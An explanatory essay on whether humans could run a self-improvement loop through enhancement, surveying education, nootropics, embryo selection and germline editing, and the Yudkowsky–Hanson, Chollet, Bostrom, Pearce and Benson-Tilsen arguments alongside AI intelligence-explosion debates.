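# Human self-enhancement and how fast a biological improvement loop can run

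## What it would mean for humans to improve their own researchers

Human self-enhancement is the deliberate use of training, drugs, devices or genetic technology to raise people's abilities above what they would otherwise be. Human intelligence amplification is the branch that aims to raise people's own thinking ability, as opposed to giving them better tools. Schooling is its oldest form, and choosing among embryos by their DNA is one of its newest. People who study artificial intelligence have also taken an interest in the subject. AI developers now use AI systems to help build the next ones, so a gain in one round may speed up the next. People also do research, some of it on brains, genes and learning, which raises the question of whether they could improve themselves in the same way.

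The idea of a mind that improves its own successors goes back to the statistician I. J. Good's 1965 paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and the result would be what he called an "intelligence explosion", with human intelligence left far behind. Good thought people would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both to build the first such machine, but ultraintelligent machines would then design all the later ones. In a human version of the argument, people would have to do more brain research for each round of improvement, not just the first.

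In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) starts with a system that is more intelligent than its creator by some amount. If that system can build a successor that improves on it by at least as much, and each successor can do the same, then enough steps lead to an intelligence far above the human level. The argument depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has a ceiling, if returns diminish (so that a 10% gain in intelligence yields only 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after), or if being more intelligent does not make a system a much better designer.

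This chain does not require a machine. Chalmers considers enhanced brains another route to an intelligence explosion, since an enhanced person may find methods of enhancement that nobody else could. He expected the speed of biological processing, and perhaps the architecture of the brain, to limit a series of such enhancements, and he suspected that it would be at best the first stage of an explosion. Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level minds, but it is not obviously what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent results. He notes that having better sex does not produce genius babies. Genetic engineering might make reproduction extendible.

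### Three conditions for a loop

In a self-improvement loop, each gain in a mind's ability makes it better at producing the next gain. For humans, such a loop has three conditions: the change has to raise thinking ability itself, the improved person has to be able to work on the next improvement, and each improvement has to add to the last instead of replacing it.

A better microscope lets a biologist see structures that used to be a blur. Her results improve, but she reasons about them no better than before, so the microscope doesn't meet the condition of improving thinking ability. It may meet the other conditions, since she can use it to inspect the lenses of the next microscope, and the next one can build on it. Instruments can therefore improve for centuries while the people who use them stay much the same.

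Some would draw the line between tool and mind elsewhere. Chalmers counts among the possible enhancements an "extended mind", a brain embedded in an environment so sophisticated that the two together have far greater capacities than the brain alone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom likewise remarks in an essay for Edge that notepads and spreadsheets boost people's "effective intelligence". On a view like that, a good enough computer is part of the thinker, and the microscope might be too. The stricter line is still more useful for asking how far the human part of the system can improve, because a better instrument leaves that part unchanged.

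A better school is harder to classify. If it teaches pupils to reason well, and they carry the skill into other subjects, it raises thinking ability. Some of its graduates may go into educational research and design a better school still. But schooling only partly meets the third condition, building on the last gain. Although each generation can add to the curriculum, every child starts out knowing nothing and has to learn all of it again. Bostrom contrasts this with software, where every new copy can start with all the knowledge of its predecessors. Much of the disagreement over whether humans already have a loop comes from how much weight people give to the gains in the curriculum and how much to the lack of such gains in the brains of new pupils.

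Suppose a child starts life with a genome that makes for stronger reasoning, and grows up to be a geneticist. Her thinking ability is higher by assumption. She can work on the next improvement if her extra ability is useful in genetics and she wants to use it there. Chalmers lists disinclination among the things that could stop an explosion, and it is a greater concern with people, who choose their own careers. Her children inherit part of her genome, so any method she invents starts from a higher base than her parents' generation had. This kind of enhancement can therefore meet all three conditions. A pill may not, because its effect wears off and a second pill that acts on the same pathway may add nothing to the first.

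### Absent, weak and slow

If a loop exists, two quantities describe it. Gain per turn is how much one turn of the loop raises the ability to carry out the next. Generation time is how long a turn takes, from an improvement to when the improved mind can make another.

Small gains and long waits between gains are easy to confuse because either can make a loop slow. A loop that adds 1% to some agreed measure of ability every year and one that adds 35% every thirty years bring a mind to almost the same level after thirty years. But speeding up the yearly loop would take bigger gains, while speeding up the other would mostly take a shorter wait.

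Work on AI distinguishes the two for a similar reason. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, separately estimates how long each AI feedback loop takes and how likely it is to keep accelerating. Training a leading model took about three months, getting a new chip technology into factories took many months, and building new chip factories took years. Yet the paper gives the slowest loop, which runs through factories, the highest chance of accelerating, at roughly 80% against 50% for software alone. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord builds a mathematical model around generation time, which he treats as a neglected parameter.

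Someone who doubts that humans can improve their own researchers may mean that the loop is absent, weak or slow. It is absent if at least one of the conditions fails: nobody's thinking improves, the improved people cannot work on the next step, or every gain starts again from zero. It is weak if the conditions hold but the gain per turn is small or shrinks. It is slow if the generation time is long, whatever the gain. One working example would refute the claim that the loop is absent. Refuting the claim that it is weak would take measured effects of a decent size, and refuting the claim that it is slow would take a quicker way round the loop. A drug that sharpened attention very slightly within an hour would make a fast, weak loop, if it made a loop at all. A genetic method that greatly improved the thinking of children who then needed decades to become scientists would make a strong, slow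 one.

An improvement loop can also be weak even when every step succeeds. In Chalmers's example, each mind improves the next, but the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Even compounded forever, they end only about 21% above the starting point.

### What an IQ point measures

Any estimate of gain per turn needs a unit, and most research on human ability uses the IQ point. Test makers scale raw scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. If scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115, roughly one in 44 scores above 130, and roughly one in 740 scores above 145. A person of average IQ who gained 15 points would score higher than 84% of the population.

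An IQ score gives a person's rank, so someone at 150 does not necessarily think one and a half times as well as someone at 100. At very high scores, even the ranking becomes unreliable. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, an online survey of possible techniques, sets a goal of many people seven standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of 205. It estimates that such people occur naturally about once in a trillion, and a trillion is more than a hundred times the number of humans alive. No test maker could find a comparison group for them, so a score of 205 is an extrapolation of the bell curve.

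Ord, writing for Forethought, shows why the choice of scale matters to arguments about loops. Elo chess ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, so progress in computer chess that looks roughly linear in Elo points is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct. IQ has the same problem, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a series of gains was steady or accelerating. It is safer to define the gain from each turn of the loop by the ability to make the next improvement, and to use IQ points as a proxy where nothing better exists.

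The evidence is mixed on how well intelligence tests stand in for research ability. The usual tests cover vocabulary, working memory, spatial skills, analogies, processing speed and puzzles. *Critical Thinking*, a 2021 paper on intelligence and real-world problems, points out that a score can reflect only what is on the test, but grants that exceptionally high scores go with earning doctorates and publishing scholarly work. *The social origins of inventors* (2017), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a study in which Aghion, Akcigit, Hyytinen and Toivanen modelled who becomes an inventor. IQ accounted for 66% of the variation that their model captured and parental education for 16%, though the model may capture only a modest part of all the differences between people. By contrast, parental education was the main factor in becoming a doctor or a lawyer, so IQ seems to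 have a particular connection with invention.

The connection also holds among people who are already very able. *Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* followed 1,586 adolescents from the top 1% in ability for more than 25 years. All had taken the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test, by the age of 13. Among those who ended with the same level of degree, whether a bachelor's, a master's or a doctorate, people with higher early scores were more likely to have at least one patent or scientific publication. The SAT is not an IQ test, and a first patent is a low bar for research ability, but the study measured actual achievements over a long period.

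A much smaller study, *Scientific Impact and Its Role in Scientific Reasoning* (2025), points the other way. It gave 75 undergraduates at a selective American university two short tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The students had to find the pattern in sets of letters and series of numbers. They also proposed alternative hypotheses, designed experiments and looked for flaws in other people's conclusions. Scores on these three scientific tasks correlated with one another but mostly not with scores on the pattern tests, except for a weak correlation (0.27) between number series and designing experiments. Students who had read more scientific articles did better at designing experiments and drawing conclusions. This is limited evidence, because the students averaged about 749 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, and correlations with a score tend to shrink when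 everyone in the sample scores high. Still, it suggests that researchers need some skills that a pattern test does not measure.

These studies also compare people who already differ. None raised anyone's IQ and then measured the effect on their research, and practice can lift a test score without making anyone a better scientist. Chalmers states the requirement without using the word "intelligence". He says that a self-amplifying capacity has to rise, meaning one whose increase brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create more of it. For humans, that would be skill at the science of improving humans. IQ is useful to the extent that it tracks this skill. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* calls IQ a "very imperfect but measurable and sufficient proxy" for problem-solving ability, which is probably about right, though there is some doubt about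 "sufficient".

### The routes

Proposals for raising human thinking ability divide by when they act. Some work on living adults:

- Education and training teach knowledge and methods of reasoning, mostly in childhood but also well into working life.
- Nootropics are drugs or supplements that healthy people take to improve memory, concentration or mental energy.
- Brain stimulation uses magnetic pulses or weak electric currents, applied from outside the skull, to alter the activity of brain regions.
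- A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads signals from the brain, or writes signals to it, and links it to a computer.
- Adult gene editing would write DNA variants associated with higher IQ into the brain cells of a grown person.
- Neural transplantation would add laboratory-grown neurons to an existing brain.

The last two are further off than the others. For adult gene editing, *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* guesses an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations, because by adulthood many of the relevant genes are no longer active, the brain has passed its windows for learning, and many cells would not receive the edit.

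Other methods act before birth:

- Embryo selection means choosing which IVF embryo to implant by its polygenic scores, numbers that predict a trait by adding up the small effects of many DNA variants.
- Iterated embryo selection would repeat that choice over several laboratory generations before any child is born.
- In vitro gametogenesis, making eggs or sperm from other cells in the laboratory, would supply the material for choosing on a larger scale.
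- Germline editing would change the DNA of an embryo, or of the cells it comes from, so that the child and its descendants carry the change.

A few worthwhile measures fall between these groups or outside them. Better infant nutrition and less lead in the water protect developing brains, though removing lead does little to make the most capable people more capable. Bostrom also lists better scientific institutions and more people working on problems, which increase what a society discovers without changing how well any one person thinks.

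Timing matters to the loop because an adult who improves her own brain can start on the next improvement straight away, whereas a baby has to grow up first. But the adult's gains end when she dies, if not before, while a germline change passes in part to her children.

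## Two views of the present: humans have no such loop, or have always had one

Most of the biological methods on that list are new or untried, but people have been passing on and adding to knowledge for thousands of years. Some writers on AI find no self-improvement loop in this history, because the human brain has stayed much the same throughout. Others see the whole history as one long self-improvement loop. The two camps accept most of the same facts, so it is hard to tell where they disagree.

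### The brain that stays the same

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had noticed that when he described an AI rewriting its own program, many people replied that humanity was already improving itself. He thought they were confusing two processes. Farming fed more people, which let some become full-time inventors and sped up invention, but the inventors' brains worked as they had before.

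Yudkowsky sorts the work behind any achievement, such as a bridge, into levels. The top level is building the bridge. The next level is the knowledge the engineer relies on, such as how gravity works. People gained that knowledge through the level below it, "metaknowledge", which means discoveries about how to discover, such as science and mathematics. The cognitive level comes next and is the neural circuitry that does the thinking. The bottom level is the process that built the circuitry, which for humans was natural selection.

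Yudkowsky grants that there is feedback among the upper levels. Knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, and the invention of science changed how fast knowledge grew. But an engineer who has built a bridge cannot use her skill to redesign her own memory, so the results of human work never change the underlying circuitry. A program might be able to redesign its own memory. Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a better way to store and retrieve memories, and the AI finds one. If its own memory uses the old method, it can switch to the new one and start the next task with a better mind.

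Yudkowsky compares the difference to what people do with the interest on a bond. If a bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends each payment, she receives $30 over three years. If she buys more bonds with the money, the payments themselves grow. Reinvesting changes the return from y = mt, a straight line over time t, to dy/dt = my, whose solution is the exponential curve y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky doesn't think equations this simple describe a real mind. They only show that old trends are a poor guide once somebody connects the output of a process to its input. By his account, knowledge has been compounding for a long time, but nobody has used the gains to improve the brain itself.

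This would matter little if the circuitry contributed only a little to discovery. Yudkowsky thinks it contributes enormously, and that people overlook this because they can't observe it. A person knows what she sees but not how her visual cortex works, so when she explains a discovery, she credits the facts and methods she is aware of. He says that to see brain circuitry vary, one has to look at a chimpanzee. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, yet the chimpanzee cannot learn physics at all. He also mentions early AI programs into which researchers typed large stores of facts, which were almost useless without circuitry to make use of them.

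Yudkowsky kept to the same distinction when he presented his 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asking economists to model gains in "cognitive intelligence" and leave "technological acceleration" aside. He also took the growth of our ancestors' brains as evidence that extra brain tissue brought increasing returns, presumably because the wiring improved along with the size. If he is right, evolution had not reached diminishing returns when it produced the human brain, and anyone who could improve the brain further might still gain a lot.

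Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon wrote in 2012 that a machine which improves itself "improves the intelligence that does the improving", in a passage Vinding quotes in *When Machines Improve Machines*. By that standard, a library doesn't count as self-improvement, even if its readers learn a great deal.

### The person and the tools as one system

Douglas Engelbart's *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), a report for the US Air Force, considers a different unit of improvement. Engelbart, the engineer best known for inventing the computer mouse, wanted to improve a trained person together with the person's "artifacts, language, and methodology". Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language includes both the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for those concepts. Methodology is how a person goes about solving a problem, and training is the practice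 that makes the other three usable. Someone with the same basic mental abilities but none of this background could not drive through traffic or borrow a library book.

Some of Engelbart's examples concern how symbols affect thought. A shepherd who has no numbers must remember what each of his 27 sheep looks like and check them off one by one, while a shepherd who can count only needs to remember the number. Engelbart also tried making thought harder by tying a pencil to a brick. People could still write, but their writing was slower and larger, and their hands got tired. He suggests that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept fewer records, done fewer calculations and written out fewer long arguments, and so would have ended up with different ideas.

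Engelbart's discussion of "regenerative" interaction is the part of the report most relevant to loops. When a person gets a better way to handle symbols, such as a screen on which she can rearrange a draft, she can form more complicated concepts. With those concepts, she can plan and carry out procedures that were previously beyond her, including new ways of handling symbols, which start the cycle again. Engelbart complains that most people who think about computers as aids to the intellect consider only the first pass through this cycle. His research plan was to pursue the quickest gains first and use them to get the next ones, starting with computer programmers.

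Engelbart denied that any of this raises "native human intelligence". He said the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, tools and training. But he thought native intelligence seldom limits people's effectiveness, and he expected gains in thinking comparable to the gains in travel since horses and sailing boats. He did not think the process was new, either. *The Augmentation System Framework* (1988) includes his remark that such systems "have always existed" and that people have often developed them unconsciously.

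### A loop without an explosion

François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, extended this view from the individual to civilisation in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted much of it in a long response, *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017). Chollet argued that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and institutions. A gifted person 10,000 years ago probably spoke a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and never learned to read, so she had few chances to use whatever abilities she had. People have been using their existing external tools to make better ones, so, he wrote, "the recursive loop has been in action for a long time".

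According to Chollet, this loop has produced steady progress and no explosion. He claimed that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as it had between 1900 and 1950, and that medicine had improved at a constant rate for decades. His explanation was that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks. As science grows, students take longer to reach the frontier, and researchers specialise more narrowly and have more trouble keeping up with one another's work.

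The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang similarly argued in *The New Yorker* in 2021 that recursive self-improvement takes place in civilisation as a whole and not in individuals. De Vries mostly accepts this point in *Until Its Time Comes*, though he rejects another of the essay's assumptions. The technologist Ramez Naam gives the example of Intel, whose engineers design new chips on computers that run on existing ones. Each generation helps with the next, yet progress has taken decades of work by thousands of people. Vinding doubts that machines designing machines would be a radical break, since people already rely on machines at almost every stage of making better ones. To him, "the intelligence that does the improving" is the whole economy of people and tools, which has been improving all along.

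In the MIRI reply, Yudkowsky disputes Chollet's straight line, arguing that a glance at world economic output refutes it because output has grown exponentially. He broadly agrees that science has advanced at a steady pace in recent times, but attributes that pace to bureaucracy. The disagreement over curves matters less than it seems to. An economy that grows by 3% a year is growing exponentially, but it takes about 23 years to double, which few people would call an explosion. Economic output is also a poor measure of thinking ability, since it rises when there are more workers and machines. Both men could accept that civilisation has a feedback loop that has so far run at a moderate speed.

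### A mathematician learns algebra

The two views disagree about what happens to a person who learns something. Imagine a mathematician who can do arithmetic and reason in words but has never learned algebra. She wants two numbers that add up to 10 and multiply to 21, so she tries a few pairs and finds 3 and 7. Next she wants the product to be 20 instead. Since 3 and 7 give 21, and 2 and 8 give 16, the smaller number must lie between 2 and 3. She can keep narrowing the range this way, but she won't reach an exact answer.

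A year later she knows algebra. She calls one number x, so the other is 10 − x, and writes x(10 − x) = 20. The standard method gives 5 − √5 and 5 + √5, or about 2.76 and 7.24. She can solve the problem for any sum s and product p, because the numbers are always (s ± √(s² − 4p))/2. She can also tell from the formula when to stop looking. If the sum is 10, no pair of real numbers has a product above 25, because the expression under the root would be negative. Before she learned algebra, she could hardly have thought of that limit, let alone been sure of it.

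For Engelbart, this is clearly an improved system. The mathematician has a new concept (the unknown quantity), symbols for it, a procedure and a year of practice, and most of the improvement is now in her head. The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* distinguishes tools that people can internalise, such as writing and Arabic numerals, from tools such as digital calculators, which do the sums but leave the user no better at mental arithmetic. Algebra is mostly the first kind. Without a pencil, the mathematician will struggle with long equations but will still think of naming the unknown, whereas a biologist who loses her microscope keeps no such advantage.

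On Yudkowsky's account, she has gained metaknowledge, but her brain's circuitry has not changed. Some process in her brain produced the idea that one letter could describe both numbers, and she has no more access to that process than she had a year ago. She cannot use algebra to make it faster or more reliable.

Both sides accept that learning changes the connections between neurons. When Yudkowsky calls human brains constant, he means that the way they adapt has stayed the same. Engelbart agrees that native intelligence doesn't change. The dispute is over whether something a person has thoroughly absorbed, such as a method of reasoning, literacy or scientific training, is part of her mind or only part of its contents. This is partly a choice of words, and Hanson treated it as one in 2008. He said that people can describe almost any new thing either as unprecedented or as another example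 of something familiar, and that the issue is which description is more useful.

There is also the factual question of how much of the work of discovery better methods can take over while the brain's circuitry stays fixed. If they could eliminate a tenth of a mathematician's work, she would finish in 90% of the time, and refining that tenth further would not help her. If they could eliminate nine-tenths, she would be ten times as fast. Yudkowsky makes a similar calculation about Engelbart's hopes for word processing. If a writer overestimates tenfold how much of the labour of writing goes into struggling with the typewriter, a word processor that he expects to bring a 20% improvement will bring only 2%, because most of the labour is thinking of good sentences and arguments.

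The algebra case favours Engelbart more than the word processor does. Finding two numbers from their sum and product used to take ingenuity, and now it takes a rule that most teenagers can learn. Algebra turned some of the hidden work into written steps, which people can inspect, teach and improve, so the share of the work that methods can take over is not fixed. Algebra also helped with later discoveries. Mathematicians developed calculus partly by using algebraic notation to describe curves as equations, and Yudkowsky himself gives calculus as an example of an insight that made a whole range of physics problems easier.

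But a person still had to think of describing a curve by an equation, because the idea didn't follow from the rules of algebra. Algebra clearly helps people work on the next improvement, but like any schooling, it only partly meets the condition that gains build on one another, because a mathematician's child still has to start with counting.

### Replies from both sides

Yudkowsky's main reply to Engelbart is that a gain in productivity proves little unless people can reinvest it. *Recursion, Magic* (2008) illustrates this with an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. If a programmer runs it on its own code, it gets faster once, and a second run usually finds nothing more to improve. Even if the extra speed let it find further savings, they would shrink each time, as in Chalmers's example, and a first gain of 20% would never grow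 past 25%. Yudkowsky puts the mouse in much the same class, though he says it would have been different if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. He adds that Engelbart imagined how someone like himself would use a computer, and that no software has yet turned an average user into Engelbart.

Hanson was not persuaded. He asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern computer tools made an office worker only 10% more productive, even at building better computer tools. He also pointed out that many great innovations let people deliberately change something they previously couldn't, and that each created new possibilities for growth. He asked why, then, only changes to mental architecture should count as recursive. Yudkowsky replied that office work was the wrong test, because it doesn't go into making better tools. That is a fair point about office work, but programming does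 go into making better tools, and Engelbart had proposed to start with programming. Yudkowsky admitted that programming languages help people write better programming languages. He doubted that the mouse had made much difference to computer science, but said he did not know.

Yudkowsky answers Chollet by returning to the chimpanzee, which also belongs to a larger system and depends on its environment. This did not stop humans from becoming far more capable. He finds it startling that anyone could deny that brains limit research. If researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, he would expect AI progress to speed up a great deal, perhaps fiftyfold. He also cites Garry Kasparov's chess win over thousands of people who coordinated their moves online as evidence that many ordinary brains do not add up to one better brain. However, scientific work is much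 easier to divide among people than a chess game is.

The people who built particle accelerators had roughly the same brains as hunter-gatherers, so nearly all the difference in what they could do must come from what they learned, the tools they had and the number of people they worked with. This is strong evidence for Chollet's view that a loop can run for a very long time on unimproved brains. It doesn't support his further claim that better brains would make no qualitative difference, because no one with an improved brain has yet taken part in the loop. The comparison with chimpanzees gives good reason to think that a better brain would be valuable, but it doesn't rule out that the gains people have made without one are self-improvement.

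The two sides draw opposite conclusions about AI. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can rewrite its own thinking either to stall or to race far ahead of humanity, whereas Chollet expected AI to join the loop that civilisation already has and expected progress to continue at roughly its old pace.

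## Two views of the future: a slow biological loop, or one that can be made strong

Yudkowsky and Chollet were arguing about people whose brains work much as their ancestors' did. If biotechnology could change the brain, they would have to argue about how large the changes would be and how long they would take. Nick Bostrom expects biological enhancement to work eventually, but expects machines to go further. A smaller group of writers thinks enhancement could be powerful enough to affect how this century turns out, and some of them would prefer it to the current race to build AI.

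### Bostrom's slow path

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on how something far more intelligent than present-day humans might arise. According to *SRG 4*, the notes of an online reading group that worked through the book that autumn, he thinks better nutrition and other existing measures can bring only modest gains, but genetic technology might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived. Bostrom thinks biological enhancement will probably succeed after enough incremental progress, whereas the path to AI is less clear and may involve sudden jumps.

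Bostrom's doubts about the biological route are mostly about how long it would take, not how strong it could be. In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), he and Carl Shulman concluded that embryo selection on its own may have "significant (but likely not drastic)" effects over the next 50 years, though large effects could accumulate over several generations. Part of the reason is that human generations are long. A daughter born from an embryo chosen in 2014 would turn 30 in about 2045. If she then chose an embryo too, her own child would turn 30 in about 2075, a decade after the 50 years were over. Shulman and Bostrom thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could speed this up by making iterated embryo selection possible. If that worked in humans, they expected "very large changes".

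In a 2014 article for The Conversation, Bostrom wrote that the ultimate limits of information processing in a machine far exceed those of a biological cortex "however far enhanced". A brain has to fit inside a skull, while the owner of an AI can copy it, edit it and buy more hardware for it. He thought enhancing people would bring forward the day when machines overtake them, rather than help them keep up, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still called enhancing humans first perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence, because more competent people would then be in charge of the transition. He thought that was worth having the transition somewhat earlier.

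The timing is a problem for this plan. Bostrom cited a survey in which leading AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2050, and many forecasters now expect it well before then. Even if it arrives in 2050, a child whose parents selected her as an embryo in 2014 would have had only about ten years as a researcher by then.

It is also unclear whether smarter people would make AI safer. MIRI's *New Paper*, a post announcing a preprint of the embryo selection paper, describes iterated embryo selection as possibly the only amplification method, apart from emulating a human brain on a computer, with effects large enough to change the odds that the first general AI is safe. MIRI could not tell whether it would raise or lower those odds. A smarter population might be wiser, but it might also speed up general AI research more than safety research, because general AI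 research is easier to divide among many people.

One participant in the reading group rewrote Good's argument with people in place of machines. Another replied that a wasp could far surpass all other wasps at every mental task and still be unable to build a simple computer, let alone a greater intelligence. Someone else pointed out that even a person far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann wouldn't have time to become an expert in every field. This is a practical problem for a human loop, since each round of improvement needs geneticists, embryologists, neuroscientists and doctors. Speeding up all of their work would take a whole community of enhanced people.

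### Pearce's biohackers

The philosopher David Pearce agrees that improving people through their children is slow. In *The Biointelligence Explosion* (2012), he expects the cumulative gains to take "hundreds and perhaps thousands of years", even when parents can choose their children's genes. He hopes instead that living adults, whom he calls biohackers, will edit their own genomes. Each would use her improved mind to plan the next edit and software to simulate its effects before making it. Each round of improvement could then take only as long as an edit takes to work, rather than decades.

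Pearce's own example shows how complicated this could get. The neuroscientist Joe Tsien and his colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that brain cells use in learning. The mice learned better but also seemed to become more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagines a person who gives herself the same extra gene, then tries to cancel the side effect with a variant of another gene, SCN9A, that raises the pain threshold. He admits that the considerations would soon "snowball" and relies on software to keep track of them.

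Algernon's law, named after the laboratory mouse in a story by Daniel Keyes, gives a general reason to expect such side effects. If evolution could easily have made people more intelligent through some change and did not, that change probably would have reduced survival or reproduction. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* lists several ways around the law. Some of the old drawbacks hardly matter any more. A brain that used more energy was a liability when food was scarce, but most people in rich countries could easily eat enough to supply one. People can also select for intelligence more strongly than nature did, and they may accept a loss of fertility that would have been selected against in nature. The law is therefore a reason to look for hidden harms, but it doesn't rule out large gains.

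Testing is a more serious difficulty for Pearce. A biohacker who wants to build on her last edit has to know whether it worked. Pearce grants that randomised trials of genetic enhancements in humans would take decades, and he expects people to go ahead without them. That would save time, but they would learn much less from each attempt. A woman who feels sharper a year after an edit can't tell from her own case whether the cause was the edit, a year of practice or wishful thinking. Waiting for good evidence could make the adult loop about as slow as the one that runs through children.

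Pearce also doesn't estimate how much an edit would add. The survey of strong methods suggests that the adult route may have a low ceiling. If so, biohackers might repeat the loop quickly for a while and then run out of things to improve.

### Benson-Tilsen's case for strong methods

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen published that survey in 2024. It opens with a table comparing the methods, and he repeatedly calls its contents "made-up numbers." The table is best read as a summary of his intuitions, and his reasons are more useful.

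Benson-Tilsen set his goal of seven standard deviations above average because he thinks safe AI requires answers to philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. He thinks most methods fall far short of this goal, and calls nootropics, brain training and ordinary brain-computer interfaces "weaksauce". But he calls germline engineering, which means making a baby from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with higher IQ, "the way that will work".

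He is confident in it partly because nobody would have to understand the brain first. Billions of people carry different combinations of DNA variants, so researchers can find out which variants go with higher scores without knowing what most of them do, and then put more of them into one genome. He roughly estimates that one form of the technique could add about 50 IQ points, for about $100,000 and a few months of laboratory work. It would require cells that scientists can grow in culture and induce to divide in the way that produces eggs and sperm. He says the main unsolved problem is resetting the chemical marks that control which genes are active, so that the embryo develops healthily.

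Even if the estimate is right, a gain of 50 points would raise a child's expected IQ from 100 to only about 150, well short of 205. Reaching 205 would take some combination of exceptional parents, stronger selection, better polygenic scores and a second generation. A second generation would complete one cycle of the improvement loop if the first had helped to improve the method, but it would also add decades.

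Benson-Tilsen argues against putting much effort into weak methods, which he defines as those that add less than 15 IQ points, partly because they produce few additional people at the top of the bell curve. In a population of a million, about 32 people have an IQ of at least 160. If 100,000 people, chosen at random, use a weak method that adds 7.5 points, that number rises to about 52. If instead only 10,000 people use a strong method that adds 45 points, it rises to about 1,600, because anyone who started at 115 or higher now reaches 160, and about one person in six starts that high.

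The comparison matters only if people with very high scores contribute much more than others. Benson-Tilsen believes that raising someone from 130 to 160 benefits the world far more than raising someone from 100 to 130, though he marks the claim as needing a citation. The long-term study of mathematically able adolescents gives the claim some support, but it didn't measure the value of anyone's work and included few people, if any, near the levels he has in mind.

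He also argues that weak methods are not much easier to develop than strong ones. Many weak methods improve alertness or focus, not general intelligence, and taking more soon stops helping, as with coffee. It is hard to find out what raises general intelligence at all, but he thinks that once researchers know, they can usually take the same method further. For example, the polygenic scores that help parents choose among a few embryos could also guide much stronger selection or editing.

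But Benson-Tilsen admits that a method for adults, even one with small early gains, would have one advantage over germline engineering, which is that enhancement researchers could use it themselves. That is a strong reason to keep looking for adult methods if the aim is a self-improvement loop and not simply a supply of geniuses.

### Denying the loop and wanting to build one

Despite his doubts about human self-improvement, Yudkowsky considers human enhancement one of the most hopeful alternatives to the present course of AI development. So does Nate Soares, his co-author on the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They explain why in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online material.

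Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want. They believe the problem is solvable, but that today's researchers can't reliably tell a real solution from one that merely sounds good. Alchemists had the same trouble and kept believing in their methods for making gold. Einstein, by contrast, worked out general relativity from sparse evidence, long before anyone had put clocks on satellites. Yudkowsky and Soares hope that people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice their own biases and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't.

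This may be too optimistic about what intelligence does. Einstein spent roughly his last thirty years on a unified field theory that never succeeded. Someone more intelligent might catch more of her own mistakes, but she might also be better at defending a wrong theory. The measured link between test scores and patents doesn't show which effect would be larger.

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer enhanced people to AI systems for this work because humans come "pre-aligned". Enhanced people would have much the same emotions and brain structure as everyone else, so others could hope to understand them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such a group might try to seize power. To reduce that risk, they would start with visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and have them work in an institution with good incentives.

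They also insist on halting the race to superintelligence first. They say enhancement is not a plan for surviving a breakthrough in 2028 or 2032, because even a large number of enhanced researchers might need years or decades to solve the alignment problem. In *Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem*, an appeal to biotech researchers and funders, they add that smarter people could help even if they couldn't solve alignment. They might design better treaties, or advance medicine so fast that there was less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI. Benson-Tilsen also pairs enhancement with delay. He says delaying AI only helps if people have a way out to work on in the meantime.

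All this is consistent with Yudkowsky's argument in 2008 that the brain's circuitry accounts for most of our ability to make discoveries and that nobody had improved it. If both claims are true, improving it is probably the largest opportunity people haven't yet taken. During the debate with Hanson, a reader asked Yudkowsky whether modifying the genes that control brain development would be the same kind of recursion as an AI rewriting itself, only slower. By Yudkowsky's definitions, the answer should be yes, provided that someone with an improved brain then worked on the next modification.

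However, the plan doesn't need a loop. Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers just capable enough to build AI safely, and one large gain might be enough. Benson-Tilsen would stop at seven standard deviations because he thinks going further would be an unnecessary risk. Pearce, by contrast, wants each improvement to help produce the next.

### Merging with AI

Elon Musk, who co-founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016, has proposed enhancing people by joining them to AI, arguing that AI will otherwise leave humans behind. In his view, phones and computers already extend people's minds, but typing with thumbs is a very slow way to communicate with them. He thinks an implant could carry far more information between brain and machine, enough that the AI would seem like another layer of the person's own mind.

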